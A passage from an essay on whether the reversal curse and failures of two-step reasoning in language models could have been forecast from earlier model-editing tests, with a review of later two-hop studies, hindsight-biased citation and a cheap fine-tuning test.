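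The influence study should have raised this share as well as the probability of claim 3, because it covered large models that had already trained on ordinary text. If the forecaster raises the probabilities for model size and two-order examples to 90% each, the share becomes 65%, and the probability of claim 4 in mid-August becomes 36%. Using the higher estimate of 71% for claim 3 raises claim 4 to only 46%. A forecaster could reasonably have expected claim 3 by then and still bet against claim 4.

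### The same hint about two-step questions

Anyone who trusted the editing tests as a guide to reversal should also have trusted them on whether a model can combine two facts. After the edit to Danielle Darrieux's native language, the model still gave the old answer when the prompt identified her through one of her films. Answering correctly takes two steps, from the film to the actress and from the actress to her language. The corresponding forecast for training is that a model that learns A→B and B→C from separate texts can't get from A to C unless it writes out B on the way (chain of thought).

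Kassner and colleagues had published a stronger hint in 2020. In another of their experiments with BERT, two facts together implied a third. For example, "leopards are faster than sheep" and "sheep are faster than snails" imply "leopards are faster than snails". The team trained BERT on all the premises and 90% of the conclusions. It got 0.01% of the held-out conclusions right, compared with 87% of the held-out inverse facts. BERT did learn to combine facts when the team added others that gave the made-up symbols more meaning. Relying on this paper would have misled a forecaster about reversal in GPT-type models, but it might have helped them with two-step questions.

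In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 invented pairs of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Each fact came in 30 paraphrases, and the two facts in a pair never appeared in the same document. For 450 of the pairs, the training set also included the two-step question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, with its answer. On the other 243, the models did well when they could first write down the spouse's name but scored at chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where probabilities could be checked, the right city was then no more probable than a random one.

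This corresponds to claim 3, and the 450 solved examples make it resemble claim 4. All three researchers had worked on the reversal paper, yet they said the complete failure surprised them.

Balesni and colleagues later dropped the word "curse" from their paper's title because they had found an exception. They trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts about real things, such as that a fictional woman's favorite programming language is Scala, which the model had learned about in its original training. They then asked who created her favorite language. The model answered about 20% of these two-step questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. It could give the second fact, such as who created Scala, only about 65% of the time, so 20% is nearly a third of the best possible score. A forecaster who had predicted chance performance for every newly trained fact would have been wrong.

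*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that a small transformer trained from scratch could combine two facts if the second had already served as a second step in its training examples. Otherwise it failed, however long it was trained. The lower layers identified the middle entity in both cases, but upper layers trained only on single facts had learned to turn a finished answer into output and could not use the middle entity to look anything up. The ordinary text Llama was trained on may well have used facts about Scala as a second step, which would explain the 20%.

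*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports a stricter condition, that each fact must have appeared in its proper position in some two-step question. The Scala result does not fit this condition, because the woman's favorite language had appeared only as a standalone fact. Nobody has yet reconciled the two findings.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, that success on two-step questions depended on exposure to two-step text. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and added two-step statements about some of them. For people in those statements, the models correctly answered up to 76% of new two-step questions. For everyone else, they scored about 1%, which is chance, in all nine versions of the training text, even though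 they recalled up to 97% of single facts about those same people. Model size made no difference between 124 million and 774 million parameters, but that range is too narrow to support much of a conclusion about the largest models.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) is the closest match to the original hint. Shi fine-tuned models to change one fact, such as a person's citizenship, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models stated the new fact 97% to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions. With the original facts, they had answered 51% to 54% on the same chains. So the models could use the changed facts in two-step questions, though less often than facts from ordinary training.

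Shi then added a loss term that made the model's internal state after "the country of citizenship of" the person resemble its state after processing the new country's name. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, although the training set contained no two-step questions. On these chains, the model could take a second step, and the weakness came from how training had stored the fact.

In other settings, the second step may be the problem. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question about birth years, even with all the facts in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues did get some correct answers from Llama 3 8B in a similar test, so this failure is not universal either. Reversal is different because models do it easily when the fact is in the prompt.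 The two failures may have related causes, but correctly predicting one is limited evidence for the reasoning behind a prediction of the other.

The forecaster would have been right that models fail to combine two newly learned facts from separate documents, at least in the settings researchers have tested most carefully, but wrong to extend this to every new fact. The editing hint was a fairly good guide to where models would have trouble. It was less reliable about whether they would fail completely, though it happened to be right about that for reversal.

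### Hints that nobody remembers

The editing tests seem to foreshadow the reversal curse partly because we now know which of their results to pick. The same tests showed that editing a fact about cheese did not affect "fromage". By the same reasoning, a forecaster would have predicted that what a model learns about cheese from English text does not carry over to other languages. The influence study is evidence against that prediction for large models, since some English texts influenced their answers in Korean and Turkish. A forecaster could therefore have drawn at least three predictions from these informal tests, of which one came true, one came partly true and one now looks doubtful.

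Berglund and colleagues cite the one-way edits as earlier evidence for their result. They had no reason to list hints about other failures, and they do not mention BERT's success at reversal, which concerned a different type of model. But a reader who follows such citations backward will find mostly hints that proved correct, while the misleading ones are scattered through papers that nobody has reason to reread.

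The likelihood ratio should compare how often a hint of this kind turns up before a real failure with how often someone could find one for a failure that never happens. The literature on language models is so large that the second figure can't be small. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the ratio for the editing evidence is 1.5 rather than 2.5, which again gives a forecast of 27% for January 2023.

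The question has the same problem, because someone has to pick reversal from the many things a model might fail to generalize before a forecaster can estimate its probability. A fair test of the method would take every failure of edited models known at the end of 2022, turn each into a forecast about ordinary training, and only then look up the results. A forecaster who gave 38% to each of the three forecasts above would have expected about one to come true. That is close to what happened, but three cases are far too few to show that the method is well calibrated.

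### An experiment for about $100

In 2022, a forecaster could have replaced most of this reasoning with a test. Berglund and colleagues put the cost of sweeps and queries to OpenAI's API at about $100 for each of their first two experiments. The first, which used invented people, is enough to settle claim 3. GPT-4, which was not yet public in 2022, wrote the invented facts and filled in the templates for paraphrases, but a person could have written the ninety short facts. Anyone who preferred not to use the API could have used GPT-J, which had been available since 2021.

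To guard against failures caused by bad training, the experiment has to test questions in the original order as well as the reverse, because zero accuracy in reverse means little if the model has not learned the fact. It also has to use several training settings. Berglund and colleagues tried all twenty combinations of four learning rates and five batch sizes on the smallest GPT-3 model, and reverse accuracy stayed near zero in every one.

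Thirty facts are enough for a strong result. If the facts count as independent trials, a model that could reverse one fact in five would miss all thirty about 0.1% of the time (0.8³⁰), while a model that guessed at random among thirty names would miss them all 36% of the time. A score of zero would therefore favor claim 3 over a one-in-five reversal rate by nearly 300 to 1. Against a one-in-ten rate, the ratio would still be about 8.5, compared with 5 for the editing and influence evidence together after correcting for their shared cause. Comparing log-probabilities would help detect weaker reverse learning.

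Claim 4 takes more work to test, because it requires several model sizes and a group of facts in both orders. But most of the work needed to test the effect of two-order examples was already done in 2020. Kassner and colleagues had published the code for their reversal experiment, so anyone could have trained a small GPT-type model instead of BERT on their invented facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 and got the result claim 4 predicts.
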